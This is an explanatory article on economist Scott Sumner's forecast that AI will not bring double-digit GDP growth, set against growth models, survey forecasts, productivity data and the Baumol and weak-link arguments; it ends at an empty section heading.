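# Scott Sumner's doubts about explosive economic growth from AI

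## Scott Sumner and what he has said about AI and growth

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much AI will speed up economic growth. Rich countries' economies now grow by roughly 2% a year. Some forecasters think that once AI can do most of the work people do, it could push growth to 30% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Scott Sumner, a retired American economist and prolific blogger, does not believe this. In *July 2026 links*, Sumner (2026) wrote, "We will not see double-digit growth in real GDP." He is an unusual doubter because he thinks highly of AI and has little patience with people who dismiss it.

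Sumner earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago in 1985, taught for 35 years at Bentley University in Massachusetts and directed the monetary policy program at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. During the 2008 financial crisis he started a blog, TheMoneyIllusion, where he argued that the Federal Reserve had caused the recession by keeping money too tight. He wants central banks to target nominal GDP, the value of an economy's output in current dollars. Nominal GDP growth is roughly real growth plus inflation, so a central bank that holds it steady lets inflation rise a little when real growth slows and fall a little when it picks up. Sumner would also have the bank take its forecasts from a market where traders buy and sell contracts on future nominal GDP. The bank would loosen or tighten policy until traders expected nominal GDP to hit the target.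 He also wrote for the blog EconLog, where he announced in *A question for anti-utilitarians* that he had closed TheMoneyIllusion and replaced it with The Pursuit of Happiness, on Substack.

### The terms and the arithmetic

Real GDP is the value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. "Final" means that the flour in a loaf of bread counts only once, in the price of the loaf. Real GDP can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour. Labor productivity is real output per hour worked. In the United States, it grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank.

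Output per hour can rise simply because workers have more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that neither more labor nor more capital explains. To find it, economists weight the growth of each input by its share of national income and subtract:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labor's share × growth of hours)

Suppose capital earns a third of national income and labor two thirds. If output and the capital stock both grow by 3% a year and hours by 1%, labor productivity grows by about 2%. TFP grows by 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3%. The other 0.7 points of productivity growth come from extra equipment per hour of work.

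Explosive growth means growth about ten times today's rate, usually put at 30% a year for the world economy. Both reports that the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticizes use that threshold. Doubling times make such rates easier to understand. An economy that grows at a constant yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
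|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 14 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

Sumner drew his line at the 10% row. His forecast therefore rules out explosive growth with a wide margin to spare.

### From danger to growth, 2017 to 2026

In March 2017, Sumner wrote about the dangers of AI on Econlib, the site that hosts EconLog. Vox had asked 17 experts about the risks, and the economist Bryan Caplan had dismissed the idea of machines turning on mankind as paranoid. Sumner said he knew nothing about the technology, but he was worried that well-informed people disagreed so sharply, which in his own field is a sign that nobody knows enough to settle the question. He also distrusted experts who call things impossible, because a professor of biotechnology had once assured him that nobody would ever clone a human being, and within two years scientists had cloned a sheep.

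Seven years later, Sumner visited the San Francisco Bay Area and spent a few days at LessOnline, a gathering that many AI people attended. He described the trip in *Melancholia*, a June 2024 post on TheMoneyIllusion. The people he met expected the present world to end soon, for better or worse, and he could not tell whether they were right. In his replies to readers below the post, he leaned further their way. He still called himself agnostic but added, "I find most of the AI skepticism arguments to be really weak." When a reader in San Francisco objected that AI had yet to replace any job in significant numbers, Sumner replied that electric power had hardly changed how people lived ten years after its development but had transformed their lives after a hundred. He suspected that the AI people would eventually turn out to be right but said he did not know when. He did not forecast GDP, though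 his comparison with electricity allows for a powerful technology that takes decades to show its effects.

In 2024, Sumner did not know whether anyone could build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. In his later Substack post *The artificial macroeconomist*, he took it as his working assumption that one would surpass him at macroeconomics, and called this likely. He thought it might help a central bank choose a better target, or interpret large amounts of live data and asset prices better than people can. Yet he expected only modest gains overall, because he believes the basic framework of macroeconomics has been in place since David Hume in the eighteenth century. He thinks macroeconomics is more like tic-tac-toe, where a genius has no advantage, than Go. His later remarks on growth similarly attribute the limit to the nature of the problem rather than to the AI's ability.

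By May 2026, Sumner was writing directly about AI and the economy. In *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*, Sumner (2026) relayed an argument from Halperin, whom he calls his favorite young macroeconomist, that interest rates would be far higher if investors expected explosive growth soon. Sumner probably gives such evidence weight, since he would let a futures market guide the central bank. He also rejected models in which an AI boom lowers interest rates, because he found their assumptions about income distribution implausible. He added that he had once thought AI might solve the problem of public debt. Ten days later, in *Ever more links (5/20/26)*, Sumner (2026) wrote that AI was becoming "increasingly people-like" but doubted that it could produce great art without consciousness.

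Sumner states his July forecast flatly, without a probability, and it sets only a ceiling on growth. He does not say how fast growth will be, when the forecast can be judged, or whether he means the United States or the world. Nearby, he writes that in 50 years people will hold a vast number of jobs that nobody can now imagine, just as the farmers who went west in the 1890s could not have imagined pet psychologists and wedding planners. He also writes that because of AI the world might change even faster over the next 11 years than over the last 11. So he expects some kind of acceleration, but he does not translate it into GDP.

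As AI advanced in 2025 and 2026, Sumner went from not knowing what it could do to thinking superintelligence likely. It is harder to tell whether those advances changed his view on growth, because he published no earlier number to compare with the July ceiling and mentions no particular model or result when he sets it. He certainly knew what the new models could do. The same post includes a long letter by Fable, Anthropic's AI model, which had been asked for the best case against Sumner's view that tight money caused the 2008–09 recession. The letter was the latest in a running exchange, and Sumner wrote a reply.

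### His reasons

Sumner's main reason is the size and variety of the economy. In *The world is bigger than you can imagine*, he argued in June 2026 that people overestimate how much any single "real" factor can affect a country like the United States. By a real factor he means a change in what the economy can produce, such as a war, a tariff or a new technology, rather than a change in money. Homebuilding, for example, made up only 6% of GDP at its peak in early 2006, and the economy kept growing in 2007 while construction collapsed. He says a policy that destroyed $300 billion of output would be enormously destructive, but the loss would be only about 1% of GDP and could easily be hidden by something else, such as an AI boom. In July he applied the idea to technology, arguing that people see the invention and lose sight of how much else the economy contains.

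This view rests on his monetary economics. Wages and prices adjust slowly, so a fall in total spending hits every market at once, which is why Sumner blames monetary mistakes for nearly all recent American recessions. A real shock usually hits one part of the economy, and it matters less in a larger economy. Overfishing could seriously harm Iceland but would barely affect the United States.

The argument depends on the assumption that AI resembles homebuilding or fishing. Sumner's own June post gives some reason to doubt this. He lists countries whose economies took off after broad reforms, including West Germany when it ended price controls in 1948, China when it improved rural property rights after 1979 and India when it deregulated in 1991. He offers them as evidence for free markets, but in each case a change on the real side also affected enough of the economy to raise overall growth.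 If AI spreads through most kinds of work, it may have more in common with those reforms than with a housing slump.

Sumner's other reason concerns how far AI will spread. Productivity in software can explode, he writes, while vast sectors of the economy move "at a snail's pace". Sumner does not calculate the combined effect, but invented numbers can illustrate it. If software and similar work made up 5% of the economy and grew by 40% a year, they would add 2 percentage points to total growth. If the other 95% grew by 2%, it would add 1.9 points, and the whole economy would grow by 3.9%. Growth in later years would depend on how these shares changed. Under the Baumol effect, slow sectors become relatively more expensive and take a larger share of spending, which would further restrain total growth. Sumner does not list the slow sectors, but he told a reader in 2024 that it would be far easier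 for AI to replace an accountant than a plumber.

He is also unconvinced that AI is already showing up in productivity figures. American output per hour grew by about 2.5% a year from the end of 2022 to the start of 2026, a percentage point faster than before the pandemic. In July Sumner drew attention to a study on the economics research site VoxEU that attributes much of the pickup to firms using their existing workers and equipment more intensively. The 2.5% rate is also barely above the American average for 1947 to 2007. Sumner thinks the real mystery is why productivity grew so fast between the Second World War and 1973, not why it slowed afterward, as economists usually ask, and anyone who sees fast growth as the exception will want strong evidence before forecasting more of it.

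### What kind of doubt this is

Sumner claims that AI will not change measured GDP much. This is separate from claiming that the technology is not very capable or that it will not make people much better off. He makes neither of those claims, and he plainly rejects the one about capability.

Sumner's writing points to gains in welfare that economic statistics cannot capture. In *The artificial macroeconomist* he notes that consumer prices in the United States have risen about eightfold since 1959. If the official index is right, his daughter should be indifferent between earning $100,000 today and $12,500 in 1959. Sumner is not sure she would take even $100,000 in 1959, when it would have made her rich, because it would have bought a rotary phone, a fuzzy black-and-white television and a Cadillac that rusted through in four or five years. He concludes that there is no "true" rate of inflation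 over such a period, so even a superintelligence could not find one. Statisticians calculate real GDP by adjusting for price changes, so the same uncertainty must apply to long-run real growth, though he does not say this explicitly. AI could improve life a great deal but have little effect on the measured growth rate.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. Sumner observes that many hotels stopped cleaning rooms every day during the pandemic, which raised their measured productivity because each night's stay required less labor. He approves of that change, but he finds the automated systems that have taken over customer phone lines worse than the call-center workers they replaced.

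On measured GDP, Sumner has publicly committed to a narrower claim than the word "skeptic" suggests. He thinks people tend to overestimate how much technology raises growth. But his July forecast would still be correct if AI raised American growth from 2% to 5% a year, which would double the economy in 14 years instead of 35. The forecast conflicts only with the view that growth will reach 10% a year or more.

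## The case for explosive growth

People who expect AI to cause explosive growth often start with history. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that the economy grows much faster today than it did before the industrial revolution, and that early farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them. He concluded that an acceleration of this size is something of a historical norm. Besiroglu's side therefore wants to explain why growth stopped speeding up, whereas Sumner treats fast growth as the exception that needs explaining.

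### How output turns into ideas

Unlike a machine, a design can be used in any number of factories at once, so a new idea can raise output everywhere. For most of history, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, builds on this argument. Around 1900, rising output stopped producing ever faster population growth, as people in richer countries were having fewer children even though their incomes were rising. Since then, GDP per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year.

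AI could restore the feedback loop if it can do the work of researchers. A company can't manufacture another thousand scientists, but it can buy more computers to run another thousand copies of a program. The copies produce ideas, the ideas raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more computers.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put this into a simple equation:

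Output = A × K^β

Here A is total factor productivity, which rises with new ideas, and K is everything that investment can expand. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to K. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Erdil and Besiroglu account for this with a US estimate, which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25% (a factor of 2^0.32). In their model, growth accelerates if β + 0.32 is greater than 1.

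Today investment can expand capital but not the number of workers. Capital's exponent, β, is about 0.3, so the sum is only 0.62. Even if a country could double both its capital and its research effort, output would rise by about 54%, too little to pay for another doubling. If AI can do all human work, investment can expand labor as well, and β rises to about 1. Doubling capital, labor and research effort then multiplies output by about 2.5, so each round of investment pays for a larger one.

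Erdil and Besiroglu call this moderately strong evidence. The theory fits the long acceleration before 1900 and the steadier growth since, but some economists attribute more of that history to institutions. Nobody has observed an economy in which investment can buy workers.

### Two routes that do not need faster innovation

Even if technology stood still, the number of AI workers could grow very quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on computer prices at the time and an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output, a normal rate in Western countries, could add AI workers and equipment fast enough to grow by 30% a year.

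This calculation depends heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain does. If the brain does ten times as much, which is within the range of estimates, each worker costs $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. But Erdil and Besiroglu expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, which would make up for a tenfold error in a little over eight years.

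A single large jump in output would also count as explosive growth if it happened quickly enough. Suppose AI takes over 90% of tasks and people move to the remaining 10%. How far output rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If the elasticity is below 1, the remaining tasks eventually limit output. At 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a 100-fold increase. Growth would average about 31% a year if that increase took 17 years, but 9.6% if it took 50. In the slower case, Sumner's forecast of no double-digit growth could still be correct.

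The 100-fold figure assumes that AI can supply unlimited amounts of every automated task. If AI increased the input to each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument the least robust of their three.

### How they answer the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and judge each one "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. One objection is that governments might limit the training of AI systems or keep them out of courtrooms and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the economic and military rewards of AI would be too great for restrictions to last worldwide. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament gave up the policy by the 1840s. This is good evidence that countries struggle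 to keep a technology from their rivals, but weaker evidence that they cannot restrict its use at home.

Another objection is that land, energy or equipment will run short. People have built on only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly a thousand times the energy people use. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that this leaves room for output to grow a hundredfold without any gains in efficiency. Equipment takes time to build, but China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, so explosive growth would require doubling a pace China has already achieved.

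Erdil and Besiroglu take slow automation more seriously. If physical work proves very hard to automate, the gains might be spread over 80 years, with growth never reaching 30% in any year. They think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible delay. They add that the last tasks to be automated are the weak links, which hold back everything else, so growth could start slowly and become extremely fast near the end. This argument holds only if AI eventually automates those last tasks.

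Customers may also insist on human teachers, therapists or chess players. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output could still rise eightfold even if people continued to do a quarter of all tasks for this reason and other goods were poor substitutes for those tasks.

They are less confident overall than these replies might suggest. If AI can do nearly everything people do, they consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", and they call any probability below 20% unreasonably low. Nine obstacles that are each unlikely can add up to a substantial risk, though the risks overlap. For instance, if intelligence is less useful than they expect, several obstacles become more serious at once.

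### Forecasts and scenarios since 2023

Their paper is an early statement of the case, and researchers have since built more detailed models. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes one called GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu also worked. According to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), GATE's standard settings produce growth of 30% a year by 2035, and growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Erdil, who led the work on GATE, nevertheless said he did not personally predict that US growth would average 30% over the next ten years.

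Some of the best-known forecasts come from people who have worked at AI companies. After leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay about the decade ahead. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes his forecast that the decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond." The same brief reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could push growth to "something like 10-15 percent per year". Amodei added in January 2026 that very high growth might come with very high unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*. Both men say "could", and neither gives a probability in these statements. Amodei's range is above Sumner's ceiling but reaches only half the usual threshold for explosive growth.

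In September 2026, Amodei's company published a more careful treatment, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), through its Anthropic Institute. The paper works out what the American economy would look like in 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI. "Cognitive work" here means management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62% of American workers.

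| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cognitive work done with AI | about 6% | about 20% | almost half |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

These scenarios are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. In the extreme one, AI can do about 80% of cognitive work and people use it for 60% of that, so AI is used for almost half of cognitive work. It does nine tenths of this work by itself. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that such an outcome would probably require AI that improves itself. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment.

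The growth in that scenario comes almost entirely from AI doing existing work and from heavy investment in equipment. The feedback from output to ideas barely matters by 2030, when the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues consider this a likely lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. The model also stops in 2030, so it cannot show whether growth of 15% would last. Growth that came only from automating office work would fade once AI had taken over most of that work.

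### How many people expect this

Few forecasters expect anything close to the extreme scenario. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the growth they actually expected, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

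The median forecast for American growth around 2030 was about 2.5% a year in every group, compared with roughly 2% in typical official and private forecasts. If progress was rapid, the experts expected growth of around 4%. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance.

In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots could help in any home or factory. Even on that assumption, economists' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was only 3.5% a year. The median among AI experts, counting company staff and policy researchers together, was 5.3%. The AI experts also gave a high estimate, which they thought growth had a 10% chance of exceeding. The median of these high estimates was 9.3%, below Sumner's ceiling.

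Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, so these medians may not represent their professions well. The experts also answered before most of the AI progress of 2026, though seeing it might not have changed many minds. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how soon it would arrive. The economists most often explained their modest forecasts by pointing out that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly.

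Debate has not narrowed the disagreement either. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100. The median AI expert put the chance at 25% and the median superforecaster at 5%. After the two groups exchanged arguments, with rewards for understanding the other side, the AI experts' median was still 25% and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%.

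### Why AI might differ from earlier technologies

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that electricity, cars and computers changed daily life without lifting growth above its usual rate. They would give most new technologies, including fusion power, a low chance of raising growth that much. They make an exception for AI because it might do nearly all human tasks cheaply, in which case the number of available workers would no longer limit output. Earlier machines left that limit in place because they took over only some tasks, and people moved on to others.

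This is a serious problem for Sumner's argument from the size of the economy. Homebuilding is a small part of the economy, but labor earns about 60% of national income, and nearly every industry depends on it. The new kinds of jobs that Sumner expects also wouldn't necessarily go to people. In the past, only people could fill such jobs, but AI that could do nearly everything people do could fill most of the new ones too, except where customers wanted a human being.

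## What computers, the internet and slow services suggest about AI

Computers are the closest precedent for AI. They became far more powerful and reached almost every workplace, yet for a long time they seemed to do little for economic growth. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the Solow productivity paradox. Dourado argues in *Heretical thoughts on AI* that Solow's remark still holds, though it predates the commercial internet and the smartphone.

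The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the official American figures. In round numbers, output per hour in US businesses grew at these rates:

| Period | Growth per year | Computing at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | nearly 3% | A few large machines |
| 1973–95 | about 1.5% | Personal computers reach offices |
| 1995–2005 | nearly 3% | Businesses and homes go online |
| 2005–19 | about 1.5% | Smartphones and cloud computing |

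Productivity grew quickly before most businesses owned a computer and about half as quickly while they were buying their first ones. The decade after 1995 was an exception to this slowdown. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, credits information technology, which helped companies reorganize their supply chains and find customers, suppliers and workers. Dourado thinks the opening of China's economy may be responsible instead.

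The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) says broadband added about one percentage point a year to growth in the late 1990s. Few American homes had broadband then, so the figure probably describes information technology as a whole. AI would have to add about eight points to lift American growth from 2% to Sumner's ceiling.

Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that by 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. He has since admitted he was wrong about the internet petering out, but he maintains that skeptics about its economic impact have won the argument "by the numbers". One of these skeptics, the economist Robert Gordon, argued in a 2016 book that recent inventions were far less fundamental than those of 1870 to 1940.

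Sumner makes little use of this record. His puzzle about why productivity grew so fast before 1973 concerns the first row of the table, and he does not base his forecast on Solow's paradox. The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the historical argument more fully in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet. He adds that growth might have slowed without these technologies, since ideas get harder to find in any one field. AI could therefore be as important as electricity and still only keep growth at 2%.

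### Why the gains might come late

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson considered four possible reasons why productivity growth was weak despite impressive AI. People might expect too much of the technology, the statistics might miss its benefits, a few firms might capture the gains at others' expense, or the gains might take time to appear. They thought this delay was the most important reason.

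They later described the pattern as a "J-curve". Suppose a firm takes ten of its hundred employees off their usual work for a year to redesign its procedures around a new technology. It pays for the same number of hours but sells less, so its measured productivity falls. The new procedures are a valuable investment, but statisticians mostly don't count them as output. Once the procedures are in use, the firm sells more with the same staff, and measured productivity rises above its old level. If many firms do this at once, national productivity dips or stagnates before it climbs.

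Electricity is the standard example. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, recounts the historian Paul David's finding that American factories took nearly half a century to reorganize around the electric dynamo, invented in the 1870s. A steam-powered factory had to cluster its machines around one engine. Electric motors could go anywhere, but owners gained the full benefit only by rearranging production, and some had to move to new sites.

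Sumner made a version of this argument himself in 2024, when he used electricity to answer a reader who doubted AI. The argument is a good reason not to dismiss a technology because of its early statistics, but it gives much weaker support to forecasts of explosive growth, because electricity's eventual gains fitted within the same long-run average growth rate of 2%.

AI could spread faster than electricity did, since firms can use it on computers they already own. But Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* points out that an AI system, unlike a spreadsheet or most other earlier software, may handle the same request differently each time. Somebody may therefore need to check the result, which can use up much of the time saved.

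### Is AI already in the figures?

Sumner is not convinced that AI explains the faster productivity growth since 2022. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the data are too thin to settle the question.

A colleague and co-author of Brynjolfsson's is more confident, though he concedes in the opening line of Geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that he should have written "probably here". Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon that productivity growth in US private business outside farming will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029, but he has not yet declared victory. His co-author on the J-curve, Syverson (2026), wrote in August that it was "still early". That month, Klein (2026) asked in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* whether productivity was accelerating at all,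 although the Federal Reserve was calling its growth strong.

The timing makes it hard to credit AI with the whole increase. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and few firms could have reorganized around it in time to raise national productivity in 2023. Productivity had also fallen during 2022, which makes the growth since then look better. Another possible explanation, from the study Sumner cited in July, is that firms have worked their existing staff and equipment harder. Even if AI caused the whole increase, the extra percentage point a year would roughly match what information technology added in the late 1990s.

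### The Baumol effect

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that playing a string quartet takes four musicians and about as much time as when the piece was written. Musicians' pay has still risen, because otherwise they would take other jobs. Concerts have therefore become more expensive compared with goods that factories make more cheaply every year. The same applies to much of nursing, teaching and childcare.

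Invented numbers show what this does to growth. Suppose a fast sector accounts for 20% of spending and grows by 30% a year, and everything else grows by 1%. The total grows by

(0.20 × 30%) + (0.80 × 1%) = 6.8%

As the fast sector's products become cheap, people buy more of them but may spend less on them overall. If the sector's share of spending falls to 5%, the total grows by

(0.05 × 30%) + (0.95 × 1%) = 2.45%

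The fast sector is still growing by 30% a year, but it adds less to total growth because its share of the total has fallen. How quickly the share falls depends on the elasticity of substitution. At 0.5, the share would fall from 20% to 5% in about six years. Above 1, the share would rise instead, and total growth would speed up.

Coey (2025) considers the extreme case where people want housing and computer code in fixed proportions. The example starts with 100 workers, half in each sector, who produce 50 units of each good. As programmers become more productive, fewer of them can write all the code people want, so the others move into construction. Eventually almost all 100 workers build houses, and the economy produces nearly 100 units of each good. Output has then nearly doubled, and growth falls to zero however much more productive programmers become. Coey notes that Baumol's original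 1967 argument for stagnation also relied on fixed proportions. Real customers are more flexible, so growth would slow but not necessarily stop.

Something like this has already happened to computers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computing has become so much cheaper that the share fell anyway.

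Sumner contrasts exploding productivity in software with vast sectors that move slowly, which is the first step of this argument. The rest, that relative prices rise in the slow sectors and spending shifts toward them, comes from Baumol and the economists who followed him.

### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treated AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation and applied Baumol's reasoning to the tasks in production. Jones's recent work builds on the idea of weak links. A faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and better engines would not have saved it. In economic research, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

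The model combines the amounts of all tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output Y, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Set today's output at 1, so that the terms inside the brackets add up to 1. Let s be the part of that sum that comes from the tasks AI will take over, which is also their share of the economy. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and an unlimited amount of a task contributes zero to the sum. If AI makes those tasks free and unlimited, only 1 − s remains, and output becomes

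(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

Jones's article introduces the idea with a σ of 0.5, which reduces the formula to 1/(1 − s). Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. The table gives the factor by which output rises.

| Share of the economy made free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 |

Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that infinite software would make the United States just 2% richer, because software makes up about 2% of its GDP. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, summarizes a larger example. If cognitive labor made up half of the economy's inputs and AI replaced all of it, GDP would rise by 19%. Spread over 20 years, that gain would add less than one percentage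 point to annual growth. The 19% figure matches an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.2.

The result depends heavily on the choice of σ. At 0.5, the same automation would double output, and if it took only ten years it would add about seven points a year, bringing total growth close to 10%. Jones and Tonetti base their 0.3 on studies of how easily firms substituted earlier machines for workers. One review of these studies supports an average of 0.3, while more recent papers put the figure between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits, because firms in the studies could also hand whole tasks over to machines, which makes substitution between tasks look easier than it is.

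The formula also holds the remaining tasks at their present level. Output would rise further if office workers who lost their jobs to AI moved into those tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this move, so the last 10% of tasks end up with ten times as many workers. Their figure for automating 90% of tasks at a σ of 0.5 is therefore a hundredfold increase, compared with tenfold in the table. Retraining an accountant as a plumber takes time, so the tenfold figure is probably the better guide to the first few years.

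### How slowly growth could explode

Jones and Tonetti used American data to fit a fuller model in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. They estimate that American TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower if businesses had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950. They measured how many tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". The estimate is therefore rough, but it favors the optimists in one respect, because it implies that most past productivity growth depended on automating more tasks.

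They then used the model to project future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the faster case, the whole economy automates like the computer industry, where TFP grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017. Growth then accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060, which means that the model breaks down. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) estimates from this path that growth would be 13% in 2040.

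Weak links therefore don't guarantee that Sumner is right. In the slow case his forecast would hold for at least the next 50 years, but in the fast case it would fail by 2040. Jones expects an outcome between continuity and transformation. Since the end of June 2026 he has been on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, where he co-wrote the scenarios with Korinek.

### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

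In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas share Sumner's doubts about explosive growth, though they believe, like the technologists, that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. They regard growth above 10% as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, but they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

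They advise people to think first about how rich a country will be and only then about its growth rate. Even their baseline would roughly double the economy in 15 years. At 16.6% a year, the economy would grow tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30.

Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth once capital replaces labor. They argue that in practice it would require five things at once:

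1. Automation must happen quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People must keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Customers must be able to buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value.
5. AI must automate research and make technology advance explosively.

The Baumol effect bears on the second condition, which fails if people spend their extra income on personal contact, scarce land or services that still need human workers. The fifth condition seems less essential than Moll and Imas suggest, at least for a short burst of growth, since the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches double-digit growth by 2030 almost without it. Sustaining such growth for decades would be much harder without faster research.

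Moll and Imas have bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win the bet even if growth reached 12%, which would prove Sumner wrong. Much like Sumner, they explain the high forecasts mainly by arguing that people who see rapid change around them assume the rest of the economy is changing just as fast.

### Can AI remove the bottlenecks?

The bottom row of the weak-links table shows why some people remain unconvinced. With 99% of the economy automated, the last 1% still limits output. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this limit disappears if AI automates the last 1% too. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because a sufficiently general AI would also automate the many difficult tasks that Jones and Tonetti, projecting from a century of data, expect to remain.

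Coey raises a different objection in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all kinds of work according to a fixed pattern, but real companies would have strong incentives to direct their research at whatever was holding production back, because inventors can earn more by removing a bottleneck as it becomes more expensive.

Innovation can also give people a substitute for a slow service. A quartet still needs four musicians, but recording let millions hear one performance. Listeners who accepted recordings no longer had to pay for four musicians' time whenever they wanted music. AI tutors and doctors could similarly substitute for some teaching and medical care, even if human teachers and doctors became no more productive.

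Experience so far gives some reason for caution. Health care and education have been growing more expensive for decades, so the reward for fixing them was already large, yet they remain slow. Jones notes that self-driving cars were still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 race that showed they could work. He also recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. An AI that could do the whole job would remove that protection, and the history of computers doesn't show how quickly the economy would grow after that.

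## What GDP statistics and interest rates can show

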